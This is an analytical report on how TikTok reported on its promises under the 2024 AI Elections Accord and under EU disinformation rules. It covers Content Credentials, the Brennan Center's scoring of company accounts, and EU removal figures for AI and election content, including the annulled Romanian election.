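# TikTok's reports on its AI Elections Accord promises and its election reporting in the EU

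## What TikTok promised and where it had to report

The Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections is a voluntary agreement in which technology companies promised to limit the harm that AI-made fakes could do to elections. The companies announced it at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, a year when more than 40 countries with a combined population of over four billion were due to vote. TikTok signed on the first day. It also had to report on its election work in the European Union under an industry code on disinformation and a law on large online platforms. The accord and the EU rules address many of the same issues, but they differ a good deal in how much a company has to disclose and who can check what it discloses.

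### The accord and its eight commitments

Twenty companies signed the accord at its launch, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). Executives from eight of them (Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok) announced it in Munich, and X was among the other twelve. Others joined later, and the Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists 27 names.

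*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) covers a narrow range of content. It defines "Deceptive AI Election Content" as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that either fake how candidates, election officials or other key figures look, sound or act, or give voters false information about when, where or how to vote. The definition excludes AI-written text and "cheapfakes", which people make with ordinary editing tools, although the signatories acknowledged that cheapfakes can do the same damage. It would also exclude a fabricated video of a riot, posted to swing a vote, unless the video showed one of those figures or misled people about voting. The accord does not cover AI models meant for research or mainly for business customers.

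They then committed themselves to eight steps. In plain terms, each company would:

1. Develop and use technology against such content, and work toward putting machine-readable marks on what people make with its AI models.
2. Assess its own AI models to find out how people could abuse them for this purpose.
3. Try to detect such content on its platform.
4. Try to deal appropriately with what it detects, while protecting satire, art, education and political speech.
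5. Share good practice with other companies, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals.
6. Tell the public how it handles such content.
7. Keep consulting civil society groups, academics and other experts.
8. Support public education about such content and help society withstand it.

TikTok both distributes content and makes AI tools. As a distributor, it committed to detecting and dealing with deceptive content on the signatories' "online distribution platforms". These commitments matter most for a video app. As a maker of AI tools, it committed to assessing its models and marking their output. TikTok (2024) told a US senator in a letter that May that it offers AI effects in the app and labels what people make with them. The other promises, on sharing, openness, consultation and education, apply to TikTok in both roles.

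According to the Munich Security Conference's *The launch of the AI Elections Accord* (2024), the commitments apply "where they are relevant" to a company's services, so a chip designer, for example, can ignore content moderation. TikTok seems to have a weaker case for treating model assessment as irrelevant, because it offers generative effects to the public.

Signatories promised to be "seeking to detect", "working toward attaching" and "exploring pathways to share", so a company that tries and fails has still kept its promise. Most of the concrete actions in the text, such as letting users report suspected fakes, are examples of what a signatory "might" or "may" do.

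### What the signatories left out

The accord has no common metrics, such as the number of fakes found, hours until removal or views before removal. One of its seven general goals is "Evaluation", meaning collective efforts to learn from experience and outcomes, but the eight commitments include no evaluator, method or date for it.

The AI Elections Accord imposes no meaningful reporting duty. The closest it comes is a promise of transparency, which a company can meet by publishing its policies, giving updates on research or informing the public about "other actions". The accord sets no reporting format or deadline, gives no outside body a right to audit a signatory's claims, and includes no penalty for a broken promise, not even expulsion. The signatories called it a "voluntary framework of principles and actions" and agreed to manage the risks in line with their own policies and practices.

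Within months of the launch, the Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable." It later collected and graded the companies' own accounts. A year after the signing, its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) argued that without compulsory reporting, agreed metrics or independent audits, outsiders often could not verify the progress that companies reported.

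It would have made sense to set different metrics for different kinds of company. A voice-cloning firm, a chip designer and a video app have little in common to measure, and a demand for uniform statistics might have kept some of them from signing. TikTok, Meta, Snap and X, however, could all have counted the deceptive election videos they removed.

The companies also committed to the accord's eight steps only "through 2024", and the text has no renewal clause, so the promise expired on 31 December of that year. The conference's organisers kept the group talking for a while. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* mentions a discussion in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 and a roundtable in Munich in February 2025. In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to companies again, asking for fresh commitments before that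 year's US midterm elections. Warner (2026) called voluntary efforts like the accord "imperfect" but counted them among the few meaningful interventions so far. MeriTalk (2026) reported that TikTok US was among the recipients of the letters.

### How Content Credentials work

Nearly everything TikTok wrote about the accord mentions Content Credentials, a record stored inside a media file of how someone made and edited the file. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), develops the standard behind them, and the accord's signatories cited that standard as an example of the marks they meant.

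Suppose that in 2024 someone used OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E 3, to make a realistic picture of a locked polling station on election day, then uploaded it to TikTok. OpenAI attached C2PA metadata to every image from that model, according to the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, a page of company statements from September 2024. The metadata is cryptographically signed, so later changes to it can be detected. TikTok's software reads the metadata and labels the picture as AI-made, without the uploader having to declare anything.

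If the person strips the metadata before uploading, the picture looks the same, but TikTok's software finds no record and can't use this method to label it. TikTok must then rely on the uploader's honesty, its own detection models, reports from users or alerts from fact-checkers.

Two other signatories described this property in replies that the Brennan Center (2025) collected. Google called Content Credentials "tamper-evident", and OpenAI wrote that people cannot easily fake or alter the information but can remove it. Both descriptions are accurate. Changes to a record can be detected, but a missing record doesn't prove that footage is fake, since plenty of genuine footage never had one. The method therefore works least well against people who want to deceive, who were the accord's concern.

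In its May 2024 letter, TikTok warned that the rise in automatic labels "may be gradual at first", because it could only read credentials that other companies had attached. It had started with images and videos, with audio to follow. It also planned to attach credentials to content made on TikTok, so that they would stay with downloaded files and other platforms could read them. It had begun doing this by September.

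A label shows viewers only how a file was made, not whether its content is deceptive. TikTok bans some AI fakes of public figures even when they are labeled.

### The EU's disinformation code

In Europe, TikTok reported under a much more detailed scheme, the Code of Practice on Disinformation. The Code began in 2018 as a set of industry standards, and its signatories strengthened it in 2022. Ó Fathaigh (2024), in *Latest reports under the Code of Practice on Disinformation*, counted 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, on matters from advertising revenue to data access for researchers. Joining is voluntary, and the European Commission explains that each signatory fills in a subscription document, picking the commitments and measures relevant to its services.

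Once a company has picked its measures, though, the format gives it less freedom over what to report than a letter does. TikTok's *Report September 2025* (2025) follows each numbered measure with a question about what the company did and, for many measures, a request for figures, often by country. One table, for example, gives the number of ads TikTok removed under its political content policy in each EU member state. The report also has to state which measures TikTok had not signed up to, so readers can see gaps that they could only guess at from a free-form letter.

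Large platforms report every six months and other signatories once a year, and the reports include chapters on elections, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025). For most of the relevant period, however, nobody had to audit them.

That changed on 1 July 2025, when the Code became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that governs large online platforms. The signatories had asked for the conversion, and the Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed it on 13 February 2025. The Code of Conduct on Disinformation website describes only technical amendments and minimal changes to the preamble. However, signatories' adherence to their commitments must now be independently audited every year, and the Code has become a benchmark for judging whether a large platform meets its DSA duty to reduce risks. Full adherence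 may count as an appropriate way of meeting that duty, as EUbusiness (2025) reported, so platforms now have a legal reason to take the Code seriously, though they can still choose their commitments.

TikTok's reports on the 2024 elections came before the audit requirement. The first reports to cover a period after the conversion, July to December 2025, appeared on 24 March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026).

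### The DSA and its election guidelines

The DSA is legally binding. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok. These platforms must assess the risks their services pose to society, including "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The Commission later opened an investigation into how TikTok had handled election risks.

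On 26 March 2024, less than six weeks after the Munich launch, the Commission published guidelines on what this duty means at election time. Its public consultation had drawn 77 replies, according to Lacourt's *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs* (2024). The guidelines are recommendations, and the right measures depend on the service and its risks. But the duty is legally binding, so a platform that takes other measures must still reduce the risks effectively.

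On generative AI, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) has the same split between makers and distributors as the accord. For services that people can use to create deceptive AI content, the Commission recommends watermarks or metadata that make the output detectable, election-focused tests before release (with written records), and filters against abusive prompts. For services that can spread such content, it asks platforms to consider:

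- rules that sharply reduce the reach of AI-made falsehoods about the electoral process, and enforcement of those rules;
- clear labels on deepfakes, which the platform should test for effectiveness and keep in place when other users share the post;
- labels for AI content in advertisements;
- moderation systems that detect AI content through watermarks, metadata and similar signals.

TikTok falls into both categories. All of this applies only as far as is technically feasible, and the Commission tells platforms to consider the effect on free expression, including parody and satire.

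The guidelines go furthest beyond the accord on measurement. The Commission recommends that platforms set specific, measurable targets for their protective measures and review after each election whether they met them. The internal review should include the average and spread of response times to rule violations and user reports, the reach and engagement of the content the platform acted on, the number of violations of election policies, and any cases of information manipulation. Reach is perhaps the most informative of these, because a platform can remove thousands of fakes and still have failed if millions of people saw them first. The Commission may demand the review in confidence and recommends that platforms publish a version of it.

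### The documents

The three requests for companies to report on the accord differed in content. Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to every signatory on 14 May 2024 with nine questions and gave them ten days to reply, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024). His questions covered labels, detection, public education and help for victims of impersonation, but he did not ask whether companies had assessed their own models for election risks. The accord's website invited progress reports on all eight commitments, and the Brennan Center asked companies to go through them by number.

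| Date | TikTok's document | Who asked for it | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2024 | Letter to Senator Warner | Warner, on 14 May 2024 | No |
| September 2024 | Statement in the accord's progress update | The accord's website | No |
| 24 September 2024 | Code report, with a focus on the European Parliament elections | The Code | Only as a commitment TikTok chose to make; no audit |
| 16 January 2025 | Letter to the Brennan Center | The Brennan Center, on 18 December 2024 | No |
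| 25 March 2025 | Code report for July to December 2024 | The Code | As above; no audit |
| September 2025 | Code report for the first half of 2025 | The Code | As above; period before audits began |
| 24 March 2026 | Code report for July to December 2025 | The Code, now part of the DSA framework | Still a chosen commitment, but with a yearly independent audit |
| Recurring | Risk assessments under the DSA | EU law | Yes |
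| After each EU election | Post-election review | The Commission's guidelines | Recommended; the Commission may demand it |

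## What TikTok told the accord's audience

TikTok reported on its accord promises three times in just under eight months. The first report, to Senator Warner, was by far the fullest, and the other two repeat large parts of it. The repetition lets a reader compare the same claim at different dates and see whether anything changed.

### Nine answers to Senator Warner

In his May 2024 letter, Warner (2024) wrote that the accord's impact would depend on the "efficacy – and durability" of what the companies did. TikTok (2024) replied on the day of his deadline, addressing his nine questions in order over seven pages.

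TikTok automatically labeled content made with its own AI effects, and that month it had begun to label uploads that carried Content Credentials. It had also required creators to label realistic AI content for more than a year, and more than 37 million of them had used the labeling tool it launched the previous autumn.

Readers can learn little about elections from the figure of 37 million. It counts people who have used the tool, so someone who once labeled a picture of a cat counts as much as someone who labels AI news clips every day. TikTok did not say how many videos they had labeled, or what share of the platform's AI videos that was. People who want viewers to mistake a fake for the real thing have no reason to use the tool.

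TikTok did not allow AI-made or edited media that falsely showed a public figure being bullied, endorsing a political view or being endorsed, even if the media was labeled. It also banned fakes of authoritative sources and crisis events. US politicians, parties and government bodies had to verify their accounts, which made impostors easier to spot. TikTok took no paid political advertising.

The accord also covers false voting information, but TikTok described no AI-specific rule against it. Such content presumably fell under its general misinformation rules. TikTok sent US users to an Election Center for reliable information. The center, built with the nonprofit Democracy Works, covered all 50 states and Washington, D.C.

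Some fakes arrive with no label or credentials. TikTok said it searched continuously for reposts of AI content it had already removed, which can work well against known fakes but not new ones. For new ones, it could draw on reports from users and from more than 250 specialist groups with their own reporting channel. It also worked with 18 accredited fact-checking organizations, which covered more than 50 languages. They assessed claims, and TikTok's moderators decided what to do about them.

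Much of the voter education was still to come. TikTok planned 12 videos with MediaWise, a media literacy program at the Poynter Institute, and a series on AI labels with guidance from WITNESS, a human rights group that specializes in video. It had already run media literacy campaigns in 18 European countries and had scheduled nine more for that year.

When Warner asked for a number or a yes or no, TikTok tended to describe a program instead. He asked for the engagement rate of its education campaigns, and it gave none. When he asked whether public figures had separate reporting tools, TikTok described the ordinary steps in the app. It did not explicitly commit to joining a common database of violating content when he asked, replying that it "welcomes the opportunity to join additional initiatives".

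Warner published replies from 20 companies that August. *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024) quotes his complaint of a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement". He did not single out any company, but the criticism fits TikTok's letter, which doesn't give the number of AI videos removed or the number of moderators, though he had not asked for either.

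### What had moved by September

TikTok next reported on its progress in a four-paragraph statement in the AI Elections Accord's progress update. The clearest advance was that TikTok had "started attaching" Content Credentials to its own content, about four months after telling Warner that it planned to. It did not say how much of its AI content carried them.

TikTok had told Warner that its software would soon read credentials on audio-only content, but in September and again in January it mentioned only images and videos. It may have added audio without saying so, but companies usually mention the promises they have kept, especially in a progress report. Cloned voices were a concern in 2024, when someone used one to imitate President Biden to New Hampshire voters, though through phone calls rather than social media.

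The September statement again said that "more than 37 million" creators had used the AI label. TikTok had reached that total by May, less than a year after launching the tool, an average of several million new users a month. It is much more likely that TikTok reused the old number than that growth stopped in late May. The claim is still true because it says "more than", but it isn't evidence of progress, and it was the only usage figure in the statement.

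TikTok also reported that it had strengthened its rules on misleading AI content, which now barred fakes of a public figure being degraded, harassed, or politically endorsed or condemned, along with fake crisis events and fake authoritative sources. Most of these bans were already in the May letter. Either TikTok had tightened the rules in the accord's first three months, or much of the change was rewording. The ban on fake political condemnations is the clearest addition. In January TikTok described the same change more modestly, as an update to "more explicitly prohibit" such content.

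TikTok's new source of expert advice was a US Elections Integrity Advisory Group, which brought in outside specialists on AI, elections, extremism and voter protection. TikTok attributed some of its stricter rules to expert advice but did not say which advice had led to which rule. It had also joined other companies in supporting an AI literacy initiative from the National Association for Media Literacy Education.

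The statement ends by directing readers to a new US Election Integrity Hub, a page in TikTok's online Transparency Center. TikTok said it was sharing progress there on its US election work, including its removal of AI content that broke the rules. It pointed to the hub again in January. The May letter had not included a count of AI removals, and TikTok did not repeat any figures from the hub in either later account. Someone who had only the accounts could not tell how many AI fakes it removed during the US campaign. A web page is also a weaker record than a number in a dated letter, because its owner can change it later. TikTok's EU reports do contain removal figures.

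### The 97% removal rate

In its letter to the Brennan Center, TikTok (2025) reused many of its sentences from September. It replaced the 37 million figure with some new numbers, the most striking of which is about removals.

After describing Content Credentials and its AI labels, TikTok wrote that this "investment in detection and labeling has paid off". It cited its proactive removal rate as evidence. Of the videos it removed under its Integrity and Authenticity policies in the third quarter of 2024, it took down over 97% before anyone reported them.

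That rate doesn't support the claim, because the Integrity and Authenticity policies cover many kinds of misinformation and deceptive behavior, and misleading AI content is only one of them. Suppose TikTok removed 1,000 videos under these policies, 20 of which were AI fakes. If it caught 975 of the other 980 by itself but removed the 20 fakes only after users reported them, its proactive rate would still be 97.5%.

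The rate also leaves out every violating video that TikTok never removed. In the same example, another 5,000 violating videos could have stayed online without changing the percentage. The rate also doesn't measure how many people watched a video before it came down. To show that an investment has "paid off", TikTok would need an earlier rate for comparison, which it didn't give. It is also unclear how labels would affect the rate, since a labeled video normally stays up.

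TikTok could have given a more relevant statistic by counting the AI videos it removed for faking a public figure in the month before the US election. In its own reply to the Brennan Center, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had rejected over 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in that month. Nobody outside OpenAI checked that number, and it counts refused requests rather than removed videos, but it is specific to AI, named politicians and a stated period.

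The other new numbers are about education, and they partly answer Warner's question about engagement, eight months late. TikTok's expert-guided media literacy videos had drawn over 80 million views, and its US Election Center more than 60 million since January 2024. TikTok had reported 170 million US users in May, so the Election Center drew roughly one view for every three users. Some people will have looked more than once, and views don't measure whether anyone got better at recognizing a fake.

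### Testing its own AI tools

TikTok's record is weakest on the second commitment, which concerns assessing its own AI models. An assessment might have tested whether someone could use TikTok's AI effects to fake a statement by a candidate or make a convincing picture of a closed polling station, and how often the safeguards failed.

TikTok doesn't describe such a test in any of its accounts. The closest it comes is in the May letter, where it answered a question about detection tools by saying that it "continues to develop and test models to assist in the detection and moderation" of AI content uploaded to the platform. Building those models is part of the third commitment, and it doesn't show what people can make with TikTok's own generators.

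The gap in May is understandable, since Warner hadn't asked about the second commitment. But the two later requests covered every commitment, and TikTok did not address the second commitment either time.

Other signatories did report on their testing. Anthropic wrote in the September update that it had tested its Claude models before elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It had also published its method and a set of quantitative evaluations. TikTok didn't argue that its effects needed less testing because they were much less powerful than a general-purpose model, though that might be right. Automatic labels on the effects are no substitute for testing, because a label does not stop anyone from making a fake.

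### How the Brennan Center scored the accounts

In February 2025 the Brennan Center graded all the signatories on what they had reported. It scored each company's reply to Warner, its statement in the progress update and its reply to the center's own request separately, marking every commitment as met, partially met or not met. For each commitment, it kept the best of the three marks. A company could also get "not applicable", as the chip designer Arm did for content policies. The center accepted the companies' claims without checking them, so "met" means a company reported relevant action in enough detail.

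The scoring appendix from the Brennan Center gives these marks for TikTok:

| Commitment | May 2024 | September 2024 | January 2025 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Assessing models | Partial | Not met | Not met | Partial |
| 3. Detection | Met | Partial | Met | Met |
| 4. Response | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 5. Sharing with industry | Met | Not met | Not met | Met |
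| 6. Transparency | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 7. Outside experts | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 8. Public education | Met | Met | Met | Met |

TikTok's final score was six commitments met and two partially met. That is a good result for a video or social media platform, as Snap scored four "met" and X scored one. But TikTok's best scores are the same as its scores for May, so its later accounts did not change its result. Its overall score reflects what it told a senator three months after signing, when it was still planning to attach Content Credentials.

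Keeping the best score makes some sense, because Warner and the Brennan Center asked for different things, and a company shouldn't lose credit for leaving out of its second letter something it had explained in its first. A "not met" can also mean only that a company didn't report on a promise, since the center defined the mark as "failure to report/no progress". TikTok got one for industry cooperation in September, when it didn't repeat what it had told Warner about its work with the Partnership on AI and other industry groups, but nothing suggests that it had stopped cooperating. The drawback is that a company can report well once, say less afterwards and keep its grade.

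Some of the marks are also debatable. The partial credit for assessing models is based only on the sentence about detection tools, and "not met" would have been fairer. The appendix cites the 97% rate to support the January "met" for detection, but that rate covers far more than AI content.

The center seems to have judged TikTok too strictly on outside experts. It marked TikTok down in September because it could not tell whether the advisory group's experts were internal or external, but TikTok had written that the group was meant to provide insights "from outside of TikTok". The May letter also named several outside partners, including MediaWise and WITNESS.

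TikTok was one of six signatories that responded at all three opportunities to report on their commitments, along with ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft and OpenAI. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half contributed to the progress update, and only 12 of the 27 replied to the Brennan Center. Companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments across the three opportunities. By the center's marks, TikTok addressed all eight commitments in May, if the sentence about detection tools counts, and six in each of its later accounts.

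### The midterms and a new US operator

On 16 March 2026, ahead of the midterms, Senator Mark Warner sent a letter to 17 companies, including TikTok US, according to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026).

Warner (2026) listed measures he wanted companies to take and invited them to commit to these publicly. Unlike his 2024 letter, this one contained no questions or deadline. Two of the measures address gaps in TikTok's earlier accounts. He asked platforms to detect manipulated media that carries no credentials or watermark, and to keep a public database of the AI-made or manipulated media that breaks their rules, which would let outsiders count the election fakes themselves. TikTok does not appear to have published a reply.

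A joint venture had taken over TikTok's US service on 22 January 2026, and Warner addressed his letter to Adam Presser, chief executive of "TikTok USDS JV". The letter went to the same address in Culver City, California, that TikTok Inc. had used on its letterhead in May 2024.

The change makes it harder to say who should answer for the earlier promises. TikTok's policy executives signed the letters of 2024 and 2025, and the accord's commitments expired more than a year before the handover. The joint venture therefore took over a service with no current promise under the accord. Warner evidently thought Presser was the person to ask for a new one, but TikTok's record from 2024 is still that of the company that signed the accord.

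Warner was angrier by the autumn. *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises* (Belmore, 2026) reported that the senator had sent a "fairly testy letter" to 25 large technology companies, accusing them of breaking their promise to remove or clearly label AI election fakes. "They have hugely failed at this," Warner told reporters on 21 October, 13 days before an election in which he was a candidate. A day earlier, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) had reported a similar warning from senior Democrats, possibly in the same letter. TikTok may well have been among the 25, since it was on the March list, but criticism of the whole group is not evidence about TikTok in particular.

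## What TikTok reported in the EU

In its reports under the EU's disinformation code, TikTok disclosed how many AI videos it removed, a figure missing from its three accounts of the accord. It also broke the number down by country and counted the views. The reports run to hundreds of pages, though, and some of the most revealing figures appear far from the election chapters.

TikTok's September 2024 report focused on the June 2024 European Parliament elections. Its next report, *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (March 2025), covers the second half of 2024 and has chapters on the French snap election and the Romanian presidential election. The September 2025 report, which has the same title, covers the first half of 2025, with chapters on the elections in Germany, Poland and Portugal and on Romania's repeat election. The March 2026 report covers the second half of 2025, with chapters on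 the elections in Ireland, Czechia and the Netherlands.

TikTok describes much the same election measures each time. It sets up a "Mission Control Centre" of staff from different safety teams, opens an Election Center in the app, and invites local experts to brief its employees. It also takes part in the Code's Rapid Response System, which lets fact-checkers and civil society groups alert platforms to problems. TikTok reports the scale of these efforts in detail, but the large totals can be misleading. In the first half of 2025, TikTok showed election notices on videos 5.3 billion times in Croatia, Germany, Poland and Romania. Users clicked on them 7.9 million times, or about once in every 680 showings.

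### The removal figures

These are TikTok's totals for the EU:

| | July–Dec 2024 | Jan–June 2025 | July–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed under the AI and edited media rules | 50,806 | 24,213 | 170,680 |
| Views of those videos | 405 million | 213 million | 513 million |
| Share removed before anyone reported them | 95.8% | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| Share removed before anyone viewed them | 45.9% | 28.9% | 91.7% |
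| Videos that creators labeled as AI | 6.4 million | 8.7 million | 10.1 million |
| Videos that TikTok labeled as AI | 3.0 million | 5.4 million | 22.3 million |
| Videos removed under the election rules | about 36,000 | about 50,000 | 26,615 |
| Videos removed under the misinformation rules | about 206,000 | about 207,000 | 218,163 |

The figures marked "about" are estimates, worked out from the share of removals that TikTok attributed to each set of rules.

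None of these numbers covers only AI content about elections. The policy behind the first row also covers media edited without AI, and it bans fake disasters and unauthorized likenesses of private individuals as well as fake politicians. The country totals follow the electoral calendar only loosely. In the second half of 2024, TikTok removed 8,742 of these videos in Greece, which had no national election. That was more than in France and nine times as many as in Romania.

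The view counts are just as hard to interpret. People in France accounted for 312 million of the 405 million views in that half-year, which included the end of the snap election and the Paris Olympics. TikTok didn't say what the videos showed. It also counted videos by the country where someone posted them and views by the country where someone watched, so dividing views by videos does not give a reliable average per video.

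The table adds to the doubts about the proactive removal rate that TikTok cited to the Brennan Center. For AI and edited media, that rate barely moved in 18 months, while the share of removed videos that TikTok caught before anyone saw them fell from 46% to 29% and then rose to 92%. The proactive rate reflected neither the decline nor the improvement. In its March 2025 summary, TikTok said it was proud that it removed the "vast majority" of violating content before anyone viewed or reported it. But for AI and edited media in the EU, people had already viewed more than half of the removed videos.

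The jump in removals in late 2025 has several possible causes. TikTok had broadened its definitions of critical events and matters of public importance, so its rules covered more deceptive AI content. It had also trained moderators to find that content faster. And there was probably much more AI video on the platform, since the number of automatic labels quadrupled. The removal total alone can't show whether TikTok was catching a larger share of the deceptive content.

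The label counts fill a gap in the accord reports, in which TikTok counted creators but not videos. In late 2024 creators applied about two-thirds of the AI labels in the EU, and a year later TikTok itself applied more than two-thirds. The change is encouraging because automatic labels don't depend on the uploader's honesty. But TikTok puts the same label on videos made with its own AI effects and on uploads that carry Content Credentials. It doesn't count the two separately, so the totals don't show how often the credentials work.

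### The Romanian election

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election on 6 December 2024, two days before the planned runoff. It acted after the release of intelligence about an online campaign for Călin Georgescu, the surprise leader of the first round, and ruled that irregularities in digital campaigning and campaign finance had undermined the fairness of the vote.

TikTok wrote in its chapter on the election that it had removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024. The chapter describes only five of them, and the sixth appears more than 200 pages earlier, in a table of networks across Europe.

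| What the network promoted | Month | Accounts | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of the Romanian government | September | 22 | 299,692 |
| Georgescu | November | 78 | 1,781 |
| Mircea Geoană, an independent candidate | November | 12 | 1,704 |
| Georgescu and the AUR party | December | 27,217 | 70,892 |
| The Social Democratic Party | December | 68 | 123 |
| Nicolae Ciucă and the PNL party | Not given | 21 | 123 |

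One of the last two rows may contain a copying error. For the Social Democratic network, TikTok listed 68 accounts but only 21 removals. It listed the same number of removals and the same number of followers, 123, for Ciucă's network.

The most important network had 27,217 accounts. According to TikTok, a seller of fake engagement ran it, and the accounts promoted Georgescu and AUR by posting comments rather than videos. Follower counts are a poor measure of such a network's reach, because its comments appear under other people's videos. The number of people who saw the comments would be a far better measure, but TikTok marked views as "not measured". TikTok also dated the network to December, after the first round on 24 November, and didn't say when the accounts had become active, so they could have been commenting throughout the campaign.

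TikTok's figures on fake engagement have a similar problem. Between 5 and 14 December, it blocked 4.4 million fake likes and 1.6 million fake follow requests in Romania. It blocked another 5.3 million likes and 2.6 million follow requests in the second half of the month. The first period began 11 days after the vote, when the election had already become a scandal. What TikTok did during the campaign matters more, but the report gives only half-year totals for that, such as the 14 million fake followers TikTok removed from July to December.

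TikTok removed 34 videos in Romania under its synthetic and manipulated media policy in the four weeks up to and including the election. This is the closest the chapter comes to a count of AI election fakes, but it includes videos on any subject, so 34 is the most election fakes TikTok could have removed under this policy in those weeks, and the true number may be lower. The rate was also low for Romania, at fewer than nine videos a week. Over the whole half-year, TikTok removed 937 such videos there, or about 36 a week. The chapter doesn't show whether AI fakes played a small part in the campaign or TikTok didn't find them in time.

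TikTok described only one AI video, a clip of Stephen the Great, a 15th-century prince of Moldavia, posted by the Social Democratic network. The clip would hardly count as deceptive content under the accord, and the same goes for the use of AI in two networks that TikTok found later. In the first half of 2025, TikTok reported a network that used AI to make profile pictures for invented people. Later that year, it removed 14 accounts that used AI-generated personas to argue for Poland's exit from the EU. The accord's definition doesn't cover invented people unless they mislead voters about how to vote.

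The most worrying Romanian figures are not in the election chapter at all. They come from a table showing how quickly TikTok enforced its election rules in each country during the half-year:

| Videos removed under the election rules, July–Dec 2024 | Romania | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Removed before anyone reported them | 78.0% | 95.0% |
| Removed before anyone viewed them | 27.8% | 75.3% |
| Removed within 24 hours | 49.8% | 88.7% |

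Romania had the lowest proactive rate in the EU and the lowest share of removals within a day. Half of the removed videos stayed up for more than 24 hours. The scandal itself may have lowered both rates, as users and officials reported more videos and moderators went back over old ones. TikTok left these numbers out of the chapter, though they are the ones a reader would most want in a review of that election.

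TikTok did better in the half-year that included Romania's repeat election in May 2025. It removed 94% of the Romanian videos before anyone reported them and 81% before anyone viewed them, but it still took more than a day to remove over a quarter.

### The French snap election

The French chapter describes a much quieter campaign. President Macron called the election on 9 June 2024, three weeks before the first round, and TikTok's election team was working by 17 June. TikTok reported no major threats and no covert networks focused on the vote. In the weeks up to the second round on 7 July, it removed more than 1,200 videos under its election rules, more than 9,000 for misinformation and 469 under its rules on AI and edited media.

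The 469 French videos and the 34 in Romania are hard to compare, because France has far more people and the counts don't measure how many fakes TikTok missed. Some of the other figures can't be compared at all. TikTok counted misinformation separately for France, but for Romania it gave a single total of more than 5,500 items for misinformation, harassment and hate speech, over a longer period. Fact-checkers reviewed 161 videos before the French election, while TikTok reported "approx. 6" fact-checking tasks for the Romanian one. Videos and tasks are different units, but six tasks is very few for an election in which TikTok said it had added more than 120 specialists to its task force.

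### Commitment 15 and the shifting dates

Commitment 15 of the Code is the nearest EU counterpart to the accord. Under it, companies that run AI systems and distribute AI content promise to "take into consideration" the transparency duties and banned manipulative practices in the EU's AI Act. TikTok signed up to the commitment's two measures and covered both in each of its reports under the Code.

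TikTok's answers repeat much of its accord accounts, including the ban on fake endorsements and the description of Content Credentials. They add some detail on TikTok's own AI systems, the weakest part of those accounts. In March 2025, TikTok wrote that it reviewed new AI systems above certain thresholds and trained staff on data protection and fairness. A year later, it had expanded the reviews, which it now described as checks of "algorithmic fairness". It had also assessed how well its AI policies worked, but didn't publish the results under this commitment. None of this is a test of whether someone could use TikTok's effects to fake a candidate.

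On the form, companies are supposed to list new measures from the past six months, but some of TikTok's entries were older. In its March 2025 report, TikTok listed adopting Content Credentials as a new measure for the second half of 2024, but elsewhere in the report it said it had started in May 2024. It also listed joining the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes the standard. According to its September 2025 report, it had joined that May too. The entry doesn't mention TikTok's one real advance in the period, attaching credentials to its own content.

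In its report on late 2024, TikTok wrote that it had "continued" to take part in the accord, which was accurate for that period. It repeated this wording in both of its reports on 2025, so it was still citing the accord as part of its work a year after the commitments had expired. TikTok named no new action under the accord in either 2025 report.

### What TikTok did not sign

TikTok never signed up to Commitment 20, under which companies promise to "empower users with tools to assess the provenance and edit history" or the authenticity or accuracy of digital content. In March 2025, TikTok said that signing up would be "imprudent" while the technology was unproven and the standards were unfinished.

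This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. In both election chapters, TikTok said it was "the first video sharing platform to put Content Credentials into practice". It also wrote that its work on AI transparency ensured a safe environment in which users "can easily identify synthetic content". If the technology was too unproven to commit to, TikTok should have been more careful about what it told users to expect.

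TikTok could reasonably support AI labels and still think Commitment 20 premature, because a label gives viewers TikTok's conclusion about a video, while Commitment 20 is about tools that let them examine the video's history for themselves. But TikTok didn't make that argument. It may also have written the explanation years earlier and never updated it. In its two later reports, TikTok dropped the explanation and referred instead to the subscription document it had filed in January 2025, which still left the commitment out.

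That document contained much bigger changes elsewhere. TikTok withdrew from 41 measures it had previously accepted, based on a comparison of the subscription tables in the March and September 2025 reports. Of these, 24 concern political advertising. TikTok bans political ads, so it could fairly argue that many of them didn't apply. The ban doesn't explain the other 17, which include measures on ad placement, research and work with fact-checkers.

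One of the 17, Measure 21.3, is directly relevant to AI labels. Under it, TikTok had described the evidence behind its labels, including advice from David Rand, an MIT researcher who studies how viewers understand different AI labels. TikTok withdrew from the measure even though the Commission's election guidelines recommend that platforms test whether their labels work.

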